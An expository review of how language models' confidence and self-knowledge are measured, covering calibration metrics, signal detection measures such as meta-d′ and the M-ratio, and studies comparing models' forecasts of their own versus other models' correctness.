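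A statistic that involves no self-assessment did better. Ren and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions varied from case to case, which requires the cases but not the correct answers. This spread explained 60% of the differences in success between tasks for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that gives every patient nearly the same risk of diabetes has probably not found anything useful in the records.

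The poor self-ratings don't show that the models misjudged their skill. Some outcomes, such as flight delays, are hard for anyone to predict from the information given, so a model may be as good as possible at such a task and still get a low AUROC. However, one of the prompts asked for the AUROC itself, and a good answer would have allowed for how predictable the outcome was. A single rating for a broad subject like "medical data" also could not have captured a model's varying success within that subject, however well it judged its own skill. When GPT-4o mini predicted different columns of the same datasets, only 19% of the variance in its success was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset.

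The Self-Execution Benchmark also tests whether models can predict behaviour that has little to do with competence. In one test, a model lists five words it associates with a target word and, in a separate conversation, predicts whether it would have listed each of several words. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Most of the words were not on the models' lists, so always replying "no" would have beaten the 50% that Ezra and colleagues give as chance. In another test, models predicted whether they would refuse a request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. In most errors, the model predicted a refusal but then answered.

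Ezra and colleagues also had each model write a question that it expected to get wrong, along with the correct answer. Llama 3.2 asked for the capital of France, and nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. A model that can supply the correct answer to a question can usually answer it when asked, so this result doesn't show that the models can't identify their weak spots. To succeed, a model needs a trick, such as asking for the second word of a phrase while giving only a scrambled code for the phrase.

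### Round numbers and wording

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of a model's replies. GPT-5.2 replied "95" in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied "100" in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those, hardly more than its overall accuracy of 78%. (This is difficult to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that the paper also reports for Gemini, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

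Even on an unusual scale from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's replies were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, as many as 21% of one model's replies fell clearly outside the range. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model had a slightly higher metacognitive efficiency. But they computed both parts of that ratio from the confidence ratings, whereas the usual measure takes task performance from the answers themselves, so the recommendation needs confirmation.

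Wording can matter even more than the scale. Kumaran and colleagues told models to pass whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma pass on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and used the most effective one in the main experiment. That experiment can show that Gemma is able to follow a threshold, but not how it behaves under a typical prompt. Xu and colleagues found that models reported more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

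To measure this noise, a researcher can put 200 questions to a model in five wordings and repeat each version five times in fresh conversations, which takes 5,000 requests. Differences between repeats show how much the replies vary by chance. Comparing the average reply for each wording then shows the effect of the prompt. Some of that effect is a general shift in confidence, and some changes which questions the model rates highest.

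Suppose that a model's confidence ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points from stable differences between questions, 8 points from the way each wording affects individual questions, and 4 points from differences between repeats. The variances are 100, 64 and 16, so only 100/180, or 56%, of the variance in single ratings reflects stable differences between questions. Averaging five repeats of one wording raises this share only to 60%, because the effect of the wording is the same in every repeat. Averaging one reply to each of five wordings raises it to 86% with the same number of requests.

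Agreement between repeats can also make a rating look more informative than it is. A model that replies "95" to everything is consistent but uninformative. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely reply, makes the repeats agree without making the reply more informative. Raising the temperature doesn't remove the default answers. At a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's replies in Dai and Wang's experiment were still multiples of five.

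If changing the wording of the question shifts all of a model's confidence estimates by the same amount, its measured overconfidence shifts by that amount too, but its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. For example, if a model with 75% accuracy gives an average estimate of 70% under one wording and 82% under another, it is underconfident by 5 points under the first and overconfident by 7 under the second. Researchers should therefore choose the wordings before seeing the results and report overconfidence for each one.

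## Scoring confidence question by question

One overall estimate and one score can't show how well a model knows its limits. McIntosh and colleagues make this objection to most research on the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which each person gives only one or two overall estimates. If a model rates its confidence in each of 100 answers, a researcher can compare each rating with the result. The average rating still serves as an overall estimate, and the differences between ratings show whether the model was less sure of the answers it got wrong.

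### Four scores for ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
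| 9 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 |

Let c be the confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

overconfidence = mean of c − mean of y = 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy at each level of confidence. A researcher groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

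ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |mean confidence − share right|

The gaps here are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.50, so ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. This is higher than the overconfidence score because the model was slightly underconfident in the middle group, and errors in opposite directions don't cancel in ECE. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, and would be 0.14 if all ten were in one group. Small groups inflate it too. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 20 answers at 80% confidence would have a gap of about 7 percentage points on average, by chance.

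The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)² = 2.10 / 10 = 0.21

Lower is better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them and the same confidence in 6, so AUROC is (15 + 3) / 24 = 0.75.

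The next table shows how the four scores change if the model lowers or raises every confidence by 0.1, or gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

| Score | As given | All 0.1 lower | All 0.1 higher | 0.6 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

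A constant shift changes the first three scores but not AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. A shift that reaches the end of the scale can change AUROC too. If the model added 0.3 and capped the result at 1, its 0.9s and 0.7s would both become 1. The last column has a perfect ECE even though its confidences carry no information about which answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* warns against ranking models by ECE for this reason.

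The Brier score gives some credit for telling right answers from wrong ones, but it mixes this with calibration and accuracy. For answers grouped by confidence, as here, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + p(1 − p)

Miscalibration, 0.06 in the example, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution, 0.09, is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, p. The last part, 0.24, depends only on p. A model that gets 95% of easy questions right and gives each answer a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.05, far better than the model in the table, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

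### Why skill raises discrimination

AUROC isn't affected by the general level of confidence, but it still depends on skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why. For a puzzle with two candidate solutions, one on the left and one on the right, the theory treats the solver's evidence as a position on a line. The positions follow one bell curve when the solution is on the right and another when it is on the left, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of skill. An unbiased solver picks "right" when the evidence lies to the right of the midpoint between the centres, and is more confident the further the evidence is from that midpoint.

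With a small d′ the curves overlap heavily, and most of the evidence lies near the midpoint whether the answer turns out right or wrong. Even a solver whose confidence uses all the evidence can't separate the two kinds of answer well. The formula for such a solver's AUROC gives these values:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC if confidence uses all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
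| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A weak model with an AUROC of 0.66 and a strong one with an AUROC of 0.80 may both be making the best possible use of what they know. The difference is evidence of a metacognitive deficit only if it is larger than skill alone would produce. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, a review, reports that people's metacognitive accuracy generally rises with task performance, both between individuals and between sessions.

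### d′, meta-d′ and the M-ratio

To estimate d′, a researcher needs two rates. The hit rate H is how often the solver picks "right" when the solution is on the right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often the solver picks "right" when it is on the left. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, the positions are +1 and −1, and d′ is 2. A solver who leans towards one side raises both rates together, so the lean largely cancels.

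Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal solver would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. An ideal solver here is one with the same relative lean towards one side, whose confidence uses all the evidence. A computer program finds the value that makes the ratings most probable. Because d′ and meta-d′ have the same units, the researcher can divide one by the other:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means it reflects only some of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the answer, for example when a solver notices a mistake.

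Suppose a strong solver has a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.72, and a weak one has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66. The strong solver's confidence is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But an ideal solver would need a d′ of only about 1.4 to reach 0.72, so the strong solver's M-ratio is roughly 1.4/2, or 0.7, while the weak solver's is 1.

In *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau present meta-d′ as a measure free of response bias. Fleming and Lau point out that this bias does affect a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy, which changes with how readily the solver gives high ratings.

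### Where these measures fail

The method assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can drop this assumption if they have another way to estimate the widths, such as changing the rewards for each answer and measuring how the choices shift. The guidance for Maniscalco and Lau's software, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, advises against estimating unequal widths from confidence ratings alone.

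Lucky guesses lower discrimination in a way the two curves don't describe well. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions, guesses the rest, and knows exactly when it is guessing. Its lucky guesses have the same low confidence as its unlucky ones, so its AUROC is 0.90. A second model that also knows exactly when it is guessing, but knows only a fifth of the answers, has an AUROC of 0.75.

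Strong models, by contrast, make too few mistakes for a reliable AUROC. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave five GPT models 108 forced-choice questions each. AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini, but their accuracies imply only six errors for GPT-5 and four for GPT-4.1 mini. Moving one of GPT-4.1 mini's errors from the bottom to the top of its confidence ranking would lower its AUROC by 0.25. One model, GPT-5.5, had no measurable AUROC, presumably because it made no errors. The study concludes that stronger models need harder questions.

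The M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is small, because it divides meta-d′ by d′. If both are truly 0.2 but d′ is estimated by chance at 0.05, the ratio is 4 instead of 1. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ avoids the division, but *Measuring metacognitive performance* found in simulations and human data that this difference falls steeply as performance rises. The M-ratio also depended on performance, though much less, and its values for the same people agreed poorly between sessions at the usual number of trials.

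*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and similarly found that all of them measured metacognition to some degree, but many depended strongly on task performance. Scores from two halves of the same data agreed closely, but scores from retests mostly did not. As one alternative, Rahnev has proposed dividing the observed AUROC by the AUROC that signal detection theory predicts, which would give the strong solver described earlier a score of 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90. Servajean and Servajean report that he still considers the M-ratio a good default.

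### A test of the deficit account

McIntosh and colleagues designed their experiment to measure skill, estimation error and metacognition separately. Each of their 151 participants saw grids of shapes with one shape missing and chose between two candidates to fill the gap. The original puzzles had four candidates, which McIntosh and colleagues reduced to two so that signal detection theory would apply. They also selected puzzles of similar difficulty.

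Participants first solved 48 puzzles without rating their confidence, which gave a baseline measure of skill. They then solved 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end they estimated their rank among 100 students and their score on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfection. Skill and estimation error came from different puzzles, so luck on one set couldn't affect both measures. Scores in the two blocks correlated at 0.75.

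The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared. Skill correlated −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and −0.43 with errors in estimated score. The metacognitive measures came from the 90 rated puzzles:

| Measure | Correlation with d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (meta-d′) | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Efficiency (M-ratio) | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| General level of confidence | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

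Weak performers therefore had less information about which of their answers were right, but they used it about as well as strong performers did. The efficiency analysis excluded six participants whose d′ was so close to zero that their ratios were extreme. Errors in d′ could have lowered the correlation between skill and efficiency, since d′ is also the denominator of the ratio, but efficiency had nearly the same correlation (−0.12) with skill in the baseline block. M-ratios for individuals are noisy, which weakens any correlation. Even if only a quarter of their variance were real, correcting for the noise would only double the upper limit of the interval, to 0.10. A large advantage for skilled people is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

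The result for confidence is harder to interpret. All participants gave similar ratings to their wrong answers, and strong performers gave much higher ratings to their right ones. The weakest, who were barely better than chance, still averaged about 2.3 on the four-point scale. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate because the best performers gave similar ratings when they were wrong. But a rating of 2 doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so the ratings can't show whether weak performers, though less confident than strong ones, were still too confident.

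A path analysis then estimated how much of the relation between skill and estimation error ran through performance on the 90 puzzles and how much through the metacognitive measures. For estimated rank, the path through performance contributed −0.69 and the metacognitive paths together +0.15, for a total of −0.54. Differences in metacognition therefore slightly reduced the Dunning–Kruger pattern. For estimated scores, the full model fitted less well and none of its paths differed reliably from zero. After McIntosh and colleagues removed the weakest paths, performance contributed −0.45 and metacognition +0.15.

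The strong path through performance is expected, because the estimation error is the estimate minus performance. The metacognitive paths are the real test of the account, and for estimated rank they clearly contradict it. McIntosh and colleagues also found that a model with performance alone did better by 2,885 points on the AIC (a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters), which they call decisive. But removing parameters from a model of the same data can improve its AIC by at most 2 points per parameter. This difference almost certainly arose because the simpler model left out the metacognitive variables and had less data to explain, so the gain adds no evidence.

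McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results refute the dual-burden account and support noise plus bias. The estimated scores also fit that explanation. Participants estimated their scores at 62 on average, against an actual average of 78, and the best performers underestimated by more than the weakest performers overestimated, the reverse of the usual asymmetry. The experiment used one kind of puzzle and a sample of university students and graduates, but the same group's earlier work on pointing and memory tasks also found that poor performance, not poor insight, produced the pattern.

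### Confidence in open-ended answers

Language models often answer questions that have no fixed options, such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" The theory's d′ describes how well a solver separates two kinds of question, but these questions don't divide into two kinds. A researcher can still label the answers right or wrong and run the usual software, but the resulting d′ measures something else.

The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, illustrates this. He had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. He calculated d′ from how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so both parts of the M-ratio measured discrimination. Mistral, the least accurate model at 42.7%, had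 the highest d′, and Gemma, the most accurate at 60.0%, had the lowest. The paper reported that the M-ratio reversed the models' ranking by AUROC.

The July 2026 version accepts that the M-ratio is undefined for such answers and uses an information measure instead:

meta-I = (information that confidence carries about correctness) / (uncertainty about correctness)

With accuracy p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The information is how much this uncertainty falls on average once we know the confidence. In the table of ten answers, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. It falls to 0.81 in the two groups where three of four answers are right and to zero in the group where both are wrong, so the average over the ten answers is 0.65. Meta-I is therefore (0.97 − 0.65) / 0.97, or 0.33.

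This result is less impressive when compared with chance. Randomly shuffling the ten confidences would still give 0.21 on average, because small groups differ by luck. Cacioli reports such shuffled baselines throughout.

Meta-I doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions and works for any kind of answer. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applies several measures of this family to people matching faces. But dividing by the uncertainty doesn't remove the effect of skill. For a solver whose confidence uses all the evidence, meta-I is about 0.06 at a d′ of 1 and 0.19 at a d′ of 2. In Cacioli's data, meta-I ranked the four models exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions, so the reversed rankings no longer appear. *Before You Interpret the Profile*, published in April 2026 before the correction, still cites the reversed rankings.

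A second finding from the previous version, that more accurate models had less informative confidence, failed because of the grading. The automatic grader accepted only close matches to a list of answers, so it often rejected correct answers that came in a longer sentence, and this affected the wordiest model most. Such a grader can also make confidence look more informative than it is. If long answers tend to have lower probabilities, low confidence will seem to predict errors even if it only predicts length.

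After Cacioli corrected the grading, the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I was −0.80 on one set of questions and 0.00 on the other. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or stronger arises by chance one time in six, and he no longer claims that accuracy and meta-I are linked. The corrected grading still contains errors. Human checks found that 18.4% of the answers the new grader rejects are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

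The model with the most informative confidence still had nearly twice the meta-I of the least informative, which was Gemma on both sets. When each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, Llama-3-Base improved from 47.8% to 74.0% correct and Gemma from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma gained less but was still more accurate, so it is the better choice of the two on this test despite its less informative confidence. All four models' confidence was least informative in science and technology. Raising the temperature made every model less accurate but hardly changed meta-I for three of them.

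All four models were quantized: their weights were stored at reduced precision to save memory. A later claim was that quantization changes which subjects a model monitors itself best in. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the M-ratio for arts and literature was the lowest of four subjects (0.61) in the quantized model and the highest (1.54) at higher precision. This claim is no longer valid as a finding about efficiency, because it is based on M-ratios for open-ended answers. The ranking of the four subjects by AUROC was the same at both precisions. That result doesn't depend on the M-ratio, but it comes from a single model, and two rankings of four subjects would match by chance one time in 24.

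### When to use meta-d′ for models

Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should use meta-d′ for AI systems whenever possible. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two real categories each: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, all reliably below 1.

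Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so it largely reflected how easy the task was for the model. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but its M-ratio did not. Mistral judging speech against writing had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek judging sentiment but a lower AUROC, because its d′ was lower. Servajean and Servajean chose this example to illustrate the problem, and it varies both the model and the task. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC mostly agreed with the M-ratio, even where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the others.

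The disagreement with Cacioli is therefore narrower than it looks. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that relabelling open-ended answers as right or wrong may violate the assumptions behind meta-d′, and they recommend caution where meta-d′ doesn't apply. For two-category tasks with thousands of trials and a d′ well above zero, the M-ratio is the better measure for comparing strong and weak models. For open-ended answers, a researcher can report AUROC or meta-I with accuracy and the number of errors, but can't treat a weak model's lower score on either measure as evidence of a metacognitive deficit.

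Many benchmarks fall between these cases because their questions have four options. One solution is to show the model only the right answer and one wrong option, as McIntosh and colleagues did with their puzzles. This makes lucky guesses more common, so the test needs more questions. The position of the right answer also has to vary, since otherwise there would be no hit and false-alarm rates to compare. Even an M-ratio near 1 would not show whether the model's confidence reflects its own chance of success or only a sense of which questions are hard for everyone.

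## Telling self-knowledge from knowledge of which questions are hard

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get the 40 easy ones right and the 40 hard ones wrong. Only A can answer the ten chemistry questions, and only B can answer the ten about music. The last column shows the probabilities given by a forecaster who has watched many other models take similar tests but has never seen A or B.

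| Questions | Number | Model A | Model B | Forecast for either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | right | right | 100% |
| Hard | 40 | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| Chemistry | 10 | right | wrong | 50% |
| Music | 10 | wrong | right | 50% |

For both models, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.98. (Each model has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, which make 2,500 right-wrong pairs. The forecasts order 2,400 of these correctly and tie on the other 100.) If model A gave these numbers as its own confidence, it would appear to have excellent self-knowledge, even though the numbers contain no information specific to A. Complete self-knowledge would raise A's AUROC only from 0.98 to 1.00 across all the questions, but from 0.50 to 1.00 on the 20 questions where the models differ.

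Calibration, AUROC and the M-ratio can't distinguish self-knowledge from knowledge of which questions are hard, because each compares a model's confidence only with that model's own results. A language model could easily learn which questions are hard from its training text, where people discuss which subjects are difficult and obscure names seldom appear.

### Another model as the forecaster

The usual control is to have a second model, B, or a predictor trained on B's internal activity, forecast model A's successes. If A has privileged access, meaning information about its own success that an outside predictor with the same data lacks, A's forecasts should be better than B's.

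A might also win because it is better at forecasting in general. Running the comparison in both directions removes this advantage:

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

"A on B" is the AUROC of A's forecasts of B's successes. If A's forecasts have an AUROC 0.05 higher than B's for every model, the first difference rises by 0.05, the second falls by 0.05, and their average stays the same.

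Both forecasters also need the same training data. If A trains on 10,000 records of its own right and wrong answers, B has to train on those same records. Otherwise, A may win only because B has never seen how A performs. Neither should solve the question while forecasting unless the other can too.

A's answer must be either hidden from both forecasters or shown to both, and the two versions test different things. A forecaster that sees the answer can check it, so this version rewards knowledge of the subject. It also gives B an advantage, because when A judges one of its own wrong answers, it often repeats the mistake that produced it, while B may not make that mistake.

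The result also depends on the choice of the second model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's merely because the two had different training data or learn differently. But a near-copy of A would probably forecast A's successes almost as well as A does, even if A's forecasts drew on its internal state. Comparing several pairs of models is therefore safer than relying on one pair.

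A much simpler outside predictor can sometimes match a model's predictions about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a test in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers did as well as the models, even though they had access only to the input before any of the model's layers had processed it.

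### Forecasting right and wrong answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* included an early version of the control. It used two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training text, and trained both to estimate P(IK), the probability of knowing the answer. On 650 trivia questions that only the first model got right, the first model's average estimate was 46.3% and the second's was 40.9%. On 826 questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 40.8% and the second's was 47.7%. In both sets, the model that got the questions right was more confident than the other, but only by about 6 percentage points.

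The researchers then trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. The two models predicted the first model's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For the second model's successes, the second model itself reached 0.872 and the first model reached 0.846. The average advantage of a model predicting itself was therefore 0.013.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison on larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but the models answered in free text. Each forecaster trained on about 10,000 of one model's answers, marked right or wrong, and then forecast whether about 3,500 others were right. The table gives the AUROCs.

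| Answer | Model whose success is forecast | Qwen forecasts | Llama forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Hidden | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Shown | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Shown | Llama3-70B | 0.875 | 0.788 |

With the answer hidden, Qwen forecast its own successes better than Llama did, but it also forecast Llama's slightly better than Llama did. The self-advantage averages 0.01, and two similar comparisons of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters give averages of 0.009 and 0.005. These averages are too small to rely on, because repeating the training can change a result by about 0.01. When Qwen2.5-7B forecast its own successes, its AUROC was 0.730 in one of those two comparisons and 0.719 in the other.

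With the answer shown, the self-advantage was about −0.02, and Qwen was better at judging Llama's answers than its own. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama as a judge to its greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the exam correctly and Llama 78.3%. That explains the lead, but Qwen may have done better on Llama's answers than on its own because the two models make different mistakes. In a test of five smaller models without any training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, and it also did better on the other four models' answers (AUROCs from 0.819 to 0.844) than on its own (0.794).

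Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. Their results rule out a large advantage on this exam, but not a small one or one confined to the minority of questions on which the models differ.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for an advantage on those questions. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe read the target's own activity at the end of the question, before it began to answer. An outside probe read another model's activity on the same question. The targets were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

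On full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside probe can therefore do well by detecting whether its own model will succeed, since the target usually succeeds on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but then scored them only where the two models had opposite results. (If they had also trained them on these questions alone, the outside probe could have learned to predict the reverse of its own model's results.)

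Self-probes then did better on all three sets of factual questions, for all three models, but had no advantage in mathematics. A further analysis added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. Averaged over layers, the self-probes' advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the factual sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and was statistically significant for all four models. On the third, Mintaka, it was significant for only one.

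However, selecting only the disputed questions favours the self-probe. Suppose model B's confidence in the opening example perfectly predicts its own successes, and we use that confidence to forecast A's successes. The AUROC is 0.80 over all 100 questions but 0 on the 20 disputed ones, because B's confidence is high exactly where A fails. A self-probe that measured only question difficulty would score 0.50 on the disputed questions and seem to have a large advantage.

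Ashuach and colleagues argue that difficulty doesn't explain the self-probes' advantage on disputed questions, because harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally. But selecting on disagreement should hurt the outside probe more, since its own model's successes now coincide with the target's failures. The advantage is still evidence that some model's activity carries information specific to that model, but it doesn't show how much of that information is in the target. The reported advantages imply that the self-probes had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, which is close to chance.

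The pattern across layers suggests that at least some of the factual advantage is real. It was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. But much of the information the probes used was cruder. When the researchers reduced each TriviaQA question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's activity kept 75% of their above-chance performance.

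The timing of the probes may explain the result for mathematics. A model can retrieve a fact while it reads the question, so its activity at the end of the question may already reveal whether it succeeded. A mathematical solution can run to hundreds of words, and the step that goes wrong may come long after the probe. Ashuach and colleagues argue instead that the structure of a problem, which any model can see, determines its difficulty. Probing the models halfway through their solutions would help decide between these explanations.

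### Comparing twenty models in pairs

Users gain little from a signal in a model's internal activity if it doesn't appear in the model's output. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, therefore studied models' stated judgments. They asked 20 models, yes or no, whether they could solve particular items from six benchmarks. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to assess its own capabilities on each item, without using them, beyond what a signal shared by all models explains.

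On factual questions, most of the variation in the models' replies followed one shared scale of difficulty. Models differed mainly in how hard an item had to seem before they said no. This could still be sensible if their actual successes followed the same scale. On SQuAD, which becomes a set of general-knowledge questions when its source passages are removed, items' positions on the confidence and performance scales had a correlation of 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed items on which nearly all the models agreed.

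They then compared the models two at a time, testing whether a model that predicts it can solve an item does better on it than a model that predicts it can't. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that would be 1 in the opening example if A and B both judged their own competence perfectly, and 0 if confidence differences were unrelated to performance differences. Tau averaged 0.037 for SQuAD and 0.025 for OmniMath, a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

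Even these small values may depend little on particular items. A model that fails every item and always predicts failure gets a high tau when paired with a competent, confident model, even though it doesn't distinguish one item from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench, a set of mathematics problems.

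The exception came mainly from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning; their median tau was 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Pairs of two reasoning models, which could both do this, showed no significant relation. Moran and Whiting wanted to measure what a model knows in advance, but a reply given after solving the problem expresses confidence after the fact.

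Moran and Whiting asked each model for a single yes-or-no answer per item. A model that is 60% confident on one item and 95% confident on another may say yes to both, so its replies don't distinguish them. When two models both say yes, their replies also don't show which is more likely to succeed. Such coarse replies could hide weak self-knowledge, which may be why Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on factual questions and Moran and Whiting did not. Another possible explanation is that the models' internal activity contains the information but their replies don't use it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to collect graded confidence and internal activity from the same models on the same disputed questions.

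### Predicting one's own behaviour

The clearest evidence of an advantage comes from asking models to predict what they will say, rather than whether they will be right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about their hypothetical responses, such as the second character of their completion of a sentence, or whether their next number in a sequence would be even. The models had to reply without reasoning in writing. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, trained on its own behaviour, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same Llama behaviour, predicted Llama with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. On average, each model predicted itself about 15 percentage points more accurately than the other model did.

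More training data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new self-predictions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have kept predicting that behaviour.

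Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would answer "Fuji" and then reading off the second letter. This fits its failure to predict details of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story it would write, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. Self-prediction also lost its advantage when the task was to predict whether a model would give in to a user who questioned its answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

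Self-simulation gives a model privileged access to its answer, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A model can predict that it would answer "Fuji" without being able to tell whether that is the right mountain. Its preference for one answer over others may provide a clue, and Binder and colleagues think this could help models forecast their own correctness. This clue would usually be weaker than the one self-simulation gives about the answer's second letter, since a model can be quite certain of a false answer.

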